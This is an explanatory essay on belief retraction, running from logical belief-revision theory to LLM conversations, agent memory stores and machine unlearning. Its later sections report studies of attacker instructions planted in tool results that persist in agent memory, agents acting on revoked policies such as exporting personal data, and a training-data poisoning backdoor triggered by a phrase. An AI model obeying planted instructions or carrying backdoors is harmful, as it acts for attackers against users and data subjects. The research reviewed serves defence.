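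Recovery is hard to avoid without creating other problems. *Severe withdrawal*, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco investigated, keeps only those beliefs that are more firmly entrenched than the one the agent is giving up. But this can make the agent lose unrelated beliefs. For example, if a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up the belief she holds more firmly will make her lose the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

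### Belief bases

The problem disappears if the agent keeps a *belief base*, a list of the beliefs it holds in their own right. It treats every other belief as a consequence of these, and drops it when the beliefs supporting it are deleted. In the Cleopatra case, your base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". To stop believing that she had a child, you have to delete both. When you later learn that she had a child, you add that sentence to the base, and this doesn't restore either of the beliefs you deleted.

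Bases can also differ between people who have the same belief set. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these two beliefs. Bob's contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy exactly when the party supports it. Since each base implies everything in the other, the two men have the same belief set.

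Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't. If they had withdrawn the belief about the party without learning that it was false, Abe would still have kept his belief about Smith, and Bob would have had no opinion about how she will vote. Abe's response matches the column "keep 'contaminated'" in the earlier table, and Bob's matches "keep the link".

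Bases also show that an agent has to choose carefully what to contract by. Suppose its base contains four sentences:

1. The assistant read the plate.
2. If the assistant read the plate, the assay was positive.
3. A colleague read the plate.
4. If the colleague read the plate, the assay was positive.

To contract by "the assay was positive", the agent must delete at least one sentence from each of the two pairs that support it. *Kernel contraction* does this by finding every minimal set of sentences that implies the unwanted belief and removing at least one sentence from each. But if only the assistant has admitted to not reading the plate, the agent should contract by the first sentence instead. It then still believes that the assay was positive, because of the colleague. A retraction usually withdraws a source, and contracting by the conclusion would also discard the evidence from every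 other source.

A base can temporarily hold contradictory reports. Classical logic allows only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it can no longer tell what it believed before. An inconsistent base is still a list of particular sentences, and the agent can repair it by deleting some of them. However, if the agent stores a conclusion as a separate entry, that conclusion stays in the base after the agent retracts the sentence it came from.

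### Spheres of possible worlds

Adam Grove showed in 1988 that a set of nested spheres can replace the selection function. The spheres contain possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be. The innermost sphere contains the worlds in which all the agent's beliefs are true, and each larger sphere adds worlds that the agent considers less plausible.

To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains any world where p is true. It then believes whatever holds in all the p-worlds of that sphere. To contract by p, it keeps the innermost sphere and adds the nearest worlds where p is false.

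Suppose again that the agent believes the assay was positive and the batch is contaminated. It trusts the assay, so the nearest alternative is a negative result from a clean batch, and worlds where the assay was wrong are farther out. If it revises by "negative", it concludes that the batch is clean. If it contracts by "positive", it considers two worlds possible, one with a positive result and a contaminated batch, the other with a negative result and a clean batch. This matches the "keep the link" column. With a different ordering of worlds, contraction could produce either of the other columns.

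When the input is compatible with some of the worlds the agent considers possible, conditioning and AGM revision both keep those worlds and drop the rest. When it is compatible with none of them, a conditioning agent has no record of which excluded worlds were more plausible, whereas an AGM agent still ranks them by plausibility and can adopt the most plausible ones compatible with the input. This ranking serves the same purpose as the conditional probabilities that Rescorla's agent keeps for events of probability zero, but without numbers.

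### Revising more than once

The original theory has trouble with a second revision, because the first produces a new belief set but no new ordering of how firmly those beliefs are held. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) gives the example of Sophia, who believes, in increasing order of firmness, that it will be sunny on Wednesday, that it will rain on Tuesday, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days, so she gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable. She cannot use her original ordering to decide which, because she has not yet worked out how firmly to believe what she heard on Monday.

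Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 to govern how the ordering changes. After an agent revises by p:

1. The p-worlds stay in the same order relative to each other.
2. The worlds where p is false also stay in the same order relative to each other.
3. A p-world that was more plausible than some not-p-world is still more plausible.
4. A p-world that was at least as plausible as some not-p-world is still at least as plausible.

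The first two postulates are a logical version of rigidity, the condition behind Jeffrey conditioning. The second also guarantees that an agent that accepts "positive" and then "negative" has the same beliefs as if it had accepted only "negative". A corrected report therefore does not affect the agent's current beliefs, as long as the correction asserts the opposite.

Many procedures satisfy all four postulates, and they can lead to different beliefs. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006) compares three of them. *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the front. *Lexicographic revision* moves every p-world ahead of every not-p-world. *Restrained revision*, which the paper introduces, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the front and otherwise uses p only to break ties.

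For example, suppose an agent thinks the assay was negative and the seal is intact. If the seal were broken, the agent would consider both assay results equally plausible. It now learns that the assay was positive.

| Plausibility | Before | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | negative, intact | positive, intact | positive, intact | positive, intact |
| Second | positive, intact | negative, intact | positive, broken | negative, intact |
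| Third | positive, broken and negative, broken (tied) | positive, broken and negative, broken (tied) | negative, intact | positive, broken |
| Fourth | | | negative, broken | negative, broken |

Then the agent learns that the seal is broken. Under natural revision, the two worlds where the seal is broken are still equally plausible, so the agent stops believing that the assay was positive, even though a broken seal gives it no reason to doubt the result. Under the other two procedures, it keeps the belief. Booth and Meyer reject natural revision because it can ignore the previous input.

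Lexicographic revision is the opposite extreme. An agent that originally considered "negative, broken" more plausible than "positive, broken" would still keep "positive" under lexicographic revision, but not under restrained revision. Restrained revision therefore makes a recent report easier to overturn, which helps if reports are often wrong but hurts if they are usually right.

### Revision that cannot be revoked

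Logicians have also studied a kind of revision that behaves like conditioning. Segerberg introduced it in *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1998) to model reasoning from suppositions. When people in a debate accept something for the sake of argument, they cannot give it up without leaving the debate.

*Irrevocable Belief Revision and Epistemic Entrenchment*, by Fermé, gives rules for an agent whose beliefs include a set of commitments. Each input permanently joins the commitments. In terms of spheres, the agent deletes every world where the input is false and cannot return to it. Revising by p and then by q is the same as revising once by "p and q", as with conditioning. If an input contradicts the commitments, the agent comes to believe every sentence, whereas a conditioning agent would have to divide by zero.

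Permanence does no harm in a debate, because everyone can start a new one with different assumptions, but an agent that treats its observations as permanent cannot start over.

Rott (2009), in *Shifting Priorities*, calls Segerberg's operation "radical revision" and suggests that an agent could leave its beliefs unchanged when an input contradicts its commitments. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, defines radical revision with a third response to such an input. Excluded worlds normally stay impossible whatever the agent learns, but if an input is true only in excluded worlds, the agent loses its entire ordering of worlds and returns to complete ignorance.

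This has an odd effect on corrections. Suppose an agent with no beliefs accepts "the assay was positive", then "the seal is broken". If it then receives "the assay was negative", it gives up both beliefs, including the one about the seal, and doesn't accept that the assay was negative. If the same message arrives again, the agent accepts it, because it now has no beliefs for the message to contradict.

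Liberatore asks what ten revision procedures can do over any sequence of inputs. A procedure can *correct* if some sequence of inputs makes any chosen world more plausible than any other. It can become *dogmatic* if the agent can end up with any chosen set of worlds ranked most plausible and all the others equally disbelieved. The last column of the table shows whether an agent that starts in complete ignorance can reach every possible ordering of the worlds.

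| Procedure | Can correct | Can become dogmatic | Can return to ignorance | Can learn any ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | yes | no | no | yes |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Full meet, plain severe | yes | yes | no | no |
| Radical | yes | yes | yes | no |

*Very radical revision* also puts every world that conflicts with the input at the bottom of the ordering, but it treats none as impossible, so a later input can bring them back. Full meet revision and the varieties of severe revision merge some levels of the ordering with each input, so the agent loses distinctions it used to make.

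All ten procedures can correct, but this means only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, and the agent may never receive it. Nine of them can never return the agent to ignorance, for a reason that Liberatore proves in a few lines:

1. Suppose that revising by p leaves the agent in complete ignorance, with all worlds equally plausible.
2. By Success, p is true in all the most plausible worlds. That is now every world, so p is a logical truth.
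3. Revising by a logical truth changes nothing, so the agent was already in complete ignorance.

This argument doesn't apply to radical revision, but only because radical revision violates Success, as it did when the agent failed to accept "negative". The proof is a good reason to include contraction as a separate operation if an agent must sometimes return to having no opinion, since no sequence of ordinary revisions can return it to that state.

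### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* add numbers to the ordering. The most plausible worlds get rank 0, and less plausible worlds get higher ranks. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. An agent believes a sentence if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher the negation's rank, the firmer the belief.

To accept p with firmness n, the agent lowers the ranks of all the p-worlds by the same amount, so that the lowest is 0. It then shifts the ranks of all the not-p-worlds together, so that the lowest is n.

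The original credences in the assay example convert conveniently to starting ranks. A clean batch with a negative assay had a probability of 0.81, nine times that of either possibility with a positive assay and 81 times that of a contaminated batch with a negative assay. Counting factors of nine gives the first a rank of 0, the two with a positive assay a rank of 1, and the last a rank of 2.

| Possibility | At the start | "Positive" accepted with firmness 2 | "Positive" lowered to firmness 0 | "Negative" returned to firmness 1 |
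|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, clean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, contaminated | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive, clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive, contaminated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the agent believes that the assay was negative and the batch is clean. After the report, it believes the assay was positive and has no opinion about the batch. Lowering the firmness to 0 is a contraction, which leaves the agent with no opinion about the assay and does not restore its belief that the batch is clean. To regain that belief, the agent has to believe again, with its original firmness of 1, that the assay was negative. The last column then matches the first exactly.

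As with Jeffrey conditioning, the agent can reverse a shift to any finite firmness if it has stored the old firmness, but it cannot reverse a shift to infinite firmness, the counterpart of certainty.

Fermé and Rott (2004), in *Revision by comparison*, note that probabilities are often given a meaning through betting odds, whereas the meaning of ranks remains largely unexplained. They propose an instruction that needs no numbers, which is to accept one sentence at least as firmly as another. Suppose a colleague tells you that Graham is negotiating with a large company, and the colleague is as sure of this as of an offer Graham has already received from a smaller company. You can then believe in the negotiations at least as firmly as you believe in the offer.

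But if your doubts about the negotiations are at least as strong as your belief in the offer, you end up doubting both. Repeated comparisons also tend to erase distinctions in the ordering. If you accept something as firmly as a logical truth, the method becomes Segerberg's irrevocable revision.

### Refusing an input

Some theories drop Success, so that an agent can reject what it hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several:

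- In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a protected core of beliefs. It rejects any input that contradicts the core and accepts all others without giving up anything in the core.
- In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent has a set of sentences that it considers credible. It revises normally by those and ignores the rest.
- In *selective revision*, the agent may accept part of an input. Told that nobody read the plate and that the batch is clean, it might accept only that nobody read the plate.

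*Shielded contraction* does the same for withdrawals by letting the agent refuse to give up certain beliefs.

These methods can protect an agent from forged corrections, but they can also prevent it from correcting its own mistakes. If a false assay result gets into the core, screened revision makes it as permanent as conditioning would. The set of credible sentences has a different weakness, which is that it ignores who sent a sentence. "The assay was negative" may be credible from the colleague who read the plate but not from a stranger, and the set can't distinguish the two reports because the sentence is the same. To take the sender into account, an agent has to revise by "the colleague says that the assay was negative" and decide separately what follows. The logic allows for that decision, which the agent can make using the error rates of retractions.

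### The cost, and the source of the ordering

All these operations require a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in general, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Storing the ordering directly is also impractical, because just thirty yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion possible worlds.

Rott shows how to store an ordering more compactly, as a list of sentences grouped into levels of priority. The innermost sphere contains the worlds where every sentence on the list is true. The next sphere adds the worlds where only sentences on the lowest level are false, and so on. Many kinds of revision then become simple edits to the list. For example, radical revision puts the new sentence on the top level, while natural revision puts it at the bottom and weakens the older sentences that conflict with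 it.

But someone still has to assign the priorities, and Rott admits that it is "not evident at all" where systems of spheres come from. The AGM postulates for revision give little help, because an agent could satisfy all of them even if it threw away all its beliefs whenever an input contradicted one of them, and kept only the input and its consequences. Only the ordering, or extra postulates that protect unrelated beliefs, can prevent a correction about one assay from erasing everything else the agent knows.

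A laboratory could base the priorities on how often past audits found each source wrong. It would then need much of the same information as a Bayesian agent with an error model, but the resulting ordering would retain less of it. The ordering can rank a colleague above an assistant, but it cannot specify how many independent reports from assistants should outweigh one from the colleague.

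## Retraction in conversations and in agents' stored memory

The methods described so far give the agent something it can edit, such as a list of observations, a network of reasons or a set of beliefs. A language model in a conversation has only its context, the text it reads before writing each reply. A retraction adds a sentence to that text, but the retracted statement stays there too.

### The withdrawn statement stays in the conversation

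Suppose a user tells a language model that an assay was positive, and the model answers that the laboratory should hold back the batch. The user then withdraws the report and asks the model to disregard it. When the model writes its next reply, its context still contains the report and its own earlier answer. The model has to work out what the request covers, leave that out of its reasoning, and reconsider its answer using the remaining evidence. Doyle's truth maintenance program does this automatically, but a language model is not guaranteed to do it.

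A developer could instead delete the report and everything after it, then run the model again. This is like recomputing from a prior, but it also discards later messages unrelated to the report. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a more selective tool, DeLLM, which stores messages outside the model and records which messages the model derived from which others. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes everything derived from it, which makes later answers somewhat less useful. Current chat systems don't delete this thoroughly, so they rely on the model to respond correctly when it reads a retraction.

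### Dropping the conclusion with its support

Park and colleagues tested this with ten open-weight models. In their simplest task, the model should choose whichever of three candidates has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. For example, if B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, the model should choose B. The user then withdraws "B has priority" and asks again. B is still the right answer, because B has the highest score. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

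The researchers adapted three existing tests in the same way. The bAbI test requires tracking a changing situation, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Task | Before the retraction | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
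|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The models could clearly do the priority task, since they made no mistakes before the retraction. Afterwards, they kept an answer that was still correct less than half the time. They often dropped the conclusion along with the retracted evidence, even when the remaining evidence was enough to justify it. The two logic tasks show the same pattern, though in bAbI the models did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

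Results varied widely between models. On the priority task, Qwen3-14B got every case right when the answer should change, but only 17% of cases when it should stay. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, scored 97% and 91%.

Reasoning helped, but some of the explanations still confused retraction with negation. After the user withdrew one candidate's priority, some models compared only the other two, as if the user had disqualified the first. This mistake also resembles the way models give up correct answers when a user objects without a reason, except that here the user had withdrawn some evidence.

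Instructions made little difference. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, and a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Park and colleagues also tested which part of the context the models relied on. They blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, between the last input token and selected passages. On the priority task, in cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the model's earlier answer raised it by 0.9. The other tasks showed no consistent difference between blocking the evidence and blocking the answer. The test can't establish which passage the models relied on, because information from a blocked passage may still reach the last token through other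 tokens.

Training worked much better. Fine-tuning five of the models on examples of each task raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points, on average, when the answer should stay the same. But training on the priority task raised accuracy on the other three by only 2 to 6 points, and Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general habit of checking what evidence is left.

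The ten models have only 4 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may fail less often. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, studied a related problem with newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash. Their agent answered yes-or-no questions about a supply chain, stored its conclusions, and later received corrections to some of the facts. When an outdated conclusion stayed in memory after the correction, the agent answered 90.7% of 462 follow-up questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%, and replacing it with an unrelated one of the same length raised it to 99.1%, so the outdated content caused the harm, not the extra text. The task was different and these scores are much higher than those of the smaller models, but the outdated conclusion still accounted for nearly all of the errors.

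### How a memory store spreads a false record

An agent that works for weeks can't keep everything in its context, so it uses a memory store, a database that persists between sessions. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how such a store usually grows.

1. New messages arrive, and the system searches the store for older records with similar meanings.
2. A language model reads the messages and the older records, then writes new records, such as facts and summaries.
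3. The system adds these to its search index.
4. In later sessions, it retrieves the records that seem relevant and puts their text into the model's context.

The model writes much of the memory itself, partly from what it wrote earlier. In one test, a small model produced 967 records from 2,795 messages. The average record could contain information from 167 messages, because records can draw on earlier summaries.

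*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one piece of planted text can travel through such a store. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and works with five memory systems. In one session, a tool returns a result containing an attacker's instruction. The attacker does nothing more, and the agent carries on with ordinary tasks. The table gives results in percent for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one area.

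| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the planted text | Later sessions in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs in which this happened at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 46 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 25 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 15 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 39 |

Four of the systems stored the planted text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, returns short facts about relationships, and these can leave out planted text that is still in its database. Mem0 more often failed to store the text, possibly because it uses a language model to pick out facts from each session.

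The planted text also spread to other records. In 18% to 40% of the later sessions where it reappeared, at least some of it came from records that the system had written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original record would have left those copies in place.

Versions of the text tuned to each memory system influenced 9% to 46% of later tasks. Filling the memory with about 48 harmless conversations beforehand reduced this to at most 5%, because the planted text then competed with many other records. Even so, with Memora the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of those runs.

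### Removing one false record and two summaries

Suppose a laboratory's agent has such a memory, and on Monday an assistant falsely reports a positive assay.

- **Record 1**, Monday, from the assistant: "Batch 12, assay positive."
- **Record 2**, Monday evening, written by the agent from record 1 and a colleague's report: "Batch 12 tested positive. Batch 13 has a broken seal."
- **Record 3**, Friday, written by the agent from record 2: "This supplier sent two problem batches this week."

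The next week, the assistant admits that nobody read the plate, and the agent believes the admission. If the agent deletes only record 1, the false result survives in the other two. Searching the store for "batch 12" would find record 2 but might miss record 3, which doesn't mention the batch. In a controlled test, *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also found that deleting a source record could leave its content in a summary.

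To remove all three, the store must have kept:

- an identifier for record 1, with its sender and date, so that the agent can match the admission to the right record;
- a link from record 2 to record 1, and another from record 3 to record 2;
- the location of every copy, including search indexes, caches, backups and anything shared with other agents.

Some copies of a deleted record are easy to overlook. Ameur and colleagues found that when Mem0 deletes a record, it writes the old text into a separate history table. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a record's influence can survive in an agent's learned skills and permissions.

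Deleting all three records would also lose the information about the broken seal. If the memory store still has the colleague's report, the agent can rewrite record 2 as "Batch 13 has a broken seal" and record 3 as "This supplier sent one problem batch this week". It should also keep the admission, so that it doesn't treat an old copy of record 1 as new information. If the admission might be forged, the agent should set the withdrawn records aside instead of erasing them. If it cancelled an order because of record 3, it needs a log that links the cancellation to the record, since deleting the record won't restore the order.

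### How far the removal should reach

The links in this example are easy to draw because someone can read all three records. In practice, a store cannot detect which parts of its context a model used when writing a summary, so Ameur and colleagues treat everything in the context at that moment as a source. Under this rule, information from a withdrawn message can survive outside the records linked to it only if the model already had it, someone repeated it in another message, or a copy left the system.

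Their purpose is privacy, but they face the same problem of finding copies. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations, and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the agent's memory. When the store made only the original messages unreadable, an attacker with access to all the files could still recover information about 67 of the secrets, because the model had copied it into other records. The attacker recovered none when the store also made every linked record unreadable. A narrower rule, which linked each record to only the three most similar items in the context, left the topics of 13 secrets readable.

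The full rule also removes a lot of valid material. If the store removes a random share *p* of all messages, a record based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a record based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while one based on four has a 96% chance. When the model summarised whole sessions, removing 1% of messages erased 73% of its records. The agent's score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the lost summaries from the remaining messages raised it to 27.9. When the model instead wrote each record from four messages, removing 1% of messages erased only 3.8% of the records. A laboratory that expects retractions should therefore have its agent write many short records instead of a few long summaries.

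An agent may need to remove less information to correct an error than to protect a secret, because a conclusion can still be right when one of its sources is wrong. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

Chae and colleagues use the term "certificate" for a set of inputs that is enough to justify a conclusion. The broken seal is a certificate for the decision to hold a batch back, even if the assay was also positive. If the store links the decision only to the seal report, withdrawing the assay leaves the decision unchanged, which is correct. If someone later withdraws the seal report as well, the link triggers a recalculation. Chae and colleagues prove that this method remains reliable through any series of corrections, as long as the agent calculates correctly and uses all the relevant inputs each time,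 including those it didn't link.

A language model can supply these links fairly well. When one model was asked which records supported each conclusion, it linked to only about half of the full history in the longest chains of reasoning, but its links led to 95% to 100% of the outdated conclusions. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two thirds of them. Selective links also avoided 44% to 57% of the recalculations, but almost none when the agent had to look up a chain of facts in which every step was essential.

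This shortcut suits conclusions that are treated as either true or false, but an agent that keeps credences usually has to lower its confidence when it loses one of two supporting reports.

### Revoked records that come back

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid and keep it, which preserves the history for audits and makes a mistaken retraction easy to reverse. The mark keeps the agent from relying on the record only if the system checks it when the agent reads from the store. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems make this check.

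Each of their nine scenarios had a revoked record that permitted something harmful and a newer policy that forbade it. In one, the old policy allowed exporting personal data to outside companies. The agent received an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models. In some runs, they wrote the old record into the store already marked as revoked, where the system allowed it. In others, they supplied plain text describing the change and left the system to detect it.

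Revocation failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded it.** Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies without marking either as revoked when they had to detect the change in plain text.
- **The system recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios, but didn't show the mark to the application, which therefore couldn't filter by it.
- **The system showed the mark but didn't enforce it.** Graphiti returned revoked records by default. Mem0 did so only when the researchers switched off its filter for expired records.

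Every search on Graphiti, and on Mem0 with its filter off, returned the revoked record and ranked it above the replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate was lowest for Grok-4-Fast, at 15%, compared with 33% for GPT-5.5, 52% for Grok-4 and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 12.9% in the five scenarios where the agent's instructions explicitly forbade the action and 81.0% in the other four, though the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

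The models received no retraction, so these failures don't show that they ignored one. The application passed on the text of both policies without marks or dates, so the models had no reliable way to identify the current one. Evidence from the defences supports this explanation.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Block a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
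| Leave out records marked as revoked | 0% |
| Leave out marked records and also instruct the model | 0% |
| Leave out marked records and older records that newer ones contradict | 0% |

Blocking actions fell well short even though the researchers gave that defence the text of the revoked policies, which a real system wouldn't have. Checking the marks before the model reads anything worked completely and is the simplest of these defences.

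The last row describes a guard the researchers designed for stores with missing or hidden marks. When the systems had to detect the change themselves, the guard prevented all unsafe actions on Mem0. On Zep, it reduced them only from 364 to 315 out of 810, because Zep splits a policy into several pieces and revokes only some of them. On Cognee and Graphiti, the agents did slightly worse with the guard than with no defence. Across all systems, it also withheld 22 of 132 current facts.

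When an early version of the guard couldn't determine which of two conflicting records was older, it kept the one that the search had ranked higher. With one store, it therefore withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records in such cases and reports the conflict.

Checking marks also fails once an agent has acted on a revoked record and stored its decision, because the decision is a new record with no mark. When the researchers saved such decisions directly in Graphiti, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even though the filter removed the original policy. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it stored only 12% of them and marked about half of those as outdated, and the rate of unsafe actions was 8% to 13%. To catch the rest, the store would have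 to link each decision to the records it was based on, as in the example of the three laboratory records.

A second agent is little help if it reads the same store. In a further test on Graphiti, a reviewing agent answered its own question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96% of cases. Even when the first agent stored nothing, the reviewer still did so in 82% of cases, because both agents had retrieved the same revoked record. With the filter applied to every agent's searches, no agent chose the unsafe action.

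### Repair and what it costs

Tools for repairing an agent's stored memory are new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change, and that none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. Several later designs have been published with such figures.

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a bad source before trying to rebuild any of it, so the agent can't use a false summary during the repair. It then rebuilds records from the remaining sources, tests them, and returns only those that pass. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected records available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none.

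That zero follows from the design, because the researchers gave the system a complete record of which records came from which others. Its ability to replace outdated records is more informative. Depending on the kind of change, it found working replacements for 5% to 45% of the potentially rebuildable records. This was over 90% of the number found by trying every possible repair, and it took 57% to 76% as much repair work. The researchers also measured task performance with a score that penalises both missing and outdated records. After a correction in one set of tool-using tasks, the score dropped by 2.8 points without repair, by 2.0 if the system only removed records, and by 1.1 with MemoRepair.

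*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit the damage earlier by keeping a new record provisional until it passes several checks. Each record includes its source, the writer's confidence, the period for which it is valid, and links to the records it came from. When the agent retracts a record, the system also revokes the beliefs derived from it, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and reverses any actions it can. The system completed 76% to 96% of 90 test cases, depending on the model. In 24 simulated refund tasks, it caused no harmful refunds with any of the five models.

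In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. MemTX and the eight other methods failed all of these cases with every model. The links were missing because the system relied on the agent to report its sources. Treating everything in the agent's context as a source, as Ameur and colleagues do, would avoid this but would also remove many more records.

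A system can still look for suspicious records in a store that has no links. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to the numbers that represent each record in a search, and measure how much this disturbs it. Planted records tend to be less stable, so the system gradually lowers the search ranking of unstable ones. On a task using hospital records, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, this reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to 2% and raised accuracy on harmless requests from 71% to 85%. But the method needs careful tuning. One poor setting lowered accuracy on a question-answering task from 61% to 32%.

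*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, compares seven ways of recovering a poisoned memory store. Removing everything from an untrusted source worked best, with a score of 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, about as low as doing nothing, because the planted facts sounded plausible. I would not rely on such detectors for ordinary mistakes either, because a careless assistant's false report of "positive" looks just like a true one.

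Even removal by source failed when a false instruction was part of an otherwise true record from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the instruction without also destroying the true information, so *memorywire* sets such records aside for a person to review.

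## Removing the influence of training data from a model

A false report in a memory store is text that someone can find and delete. If a developer has trained a language model on the report, the report's effect is somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The weights do not include a record of the observations that produced them.

### Why a developer cannot subtract one example

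During training, the model predicts part of an example. The training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The model uses the same weights for many predictions, so an example about one batch of medicine can change what the model writes about other batches. Each adjustment also depends on the weights produced by earlier adjustments.

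Even a model with a single weight has this problem. Suppose the weight is an estimate of a contaminant's concentration. It starts at 0, and each reading moves it halfway to the measured value. A false reading of 10 moves it to 5, and a true reading of 4 then moves it to 4.5. If the developer retracts the false reading by subtracting the 5 it added, the estimate becomes −0.5. Without the false reading, the estimate would have been 2. The subtraction gives the wrong result because the false reading also changed the effect of the true one, which lowered the estimate by 0.5 instead of raising it by 2.

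With only one weight, the developer can work out that the second reading halved the effect of the first, so the right amount to subtract is 2.5. In a large network, millions of later weight updates alter the effect of each earlier one, and no simple formula describes how. A Bayesian agent can often divide out a withdrawn observation's likelihood, but a trained network has no separate factor for each example that could be divided out.

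### How few false documents are enough

More good data doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a few bad documents. To test this, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). The documents taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this study the behaviour was harmless, and the model wrote gibberish after a certain phrase.

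The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

Ten correct records about a batch can outweigh one false record about it, but a million correct records about other batches cannot. Similarly, the trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so the clean text contained no evidence against what the model learned from them.

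The success of other attacks may depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned, rather than the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found this for an attack that gave a model a hidden preference. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000.

### Retraining without the data

The surest remedy is to delete the false documents and train a new model on the rest. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use this retraining to define *machine unlearning*, the removal of particular training data's influence from a model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data.

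Retraining meets this definition automatically, so we only need to check that the right documents were removed. But it takes as much compute as the original training, which is usually prohibitive for a large language model. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop making the withdrawn claim. If other documents contain the same information, the new model will learn it from them, just as an agent should still hold back a batch with a broken seal after someone withdraws the assay.

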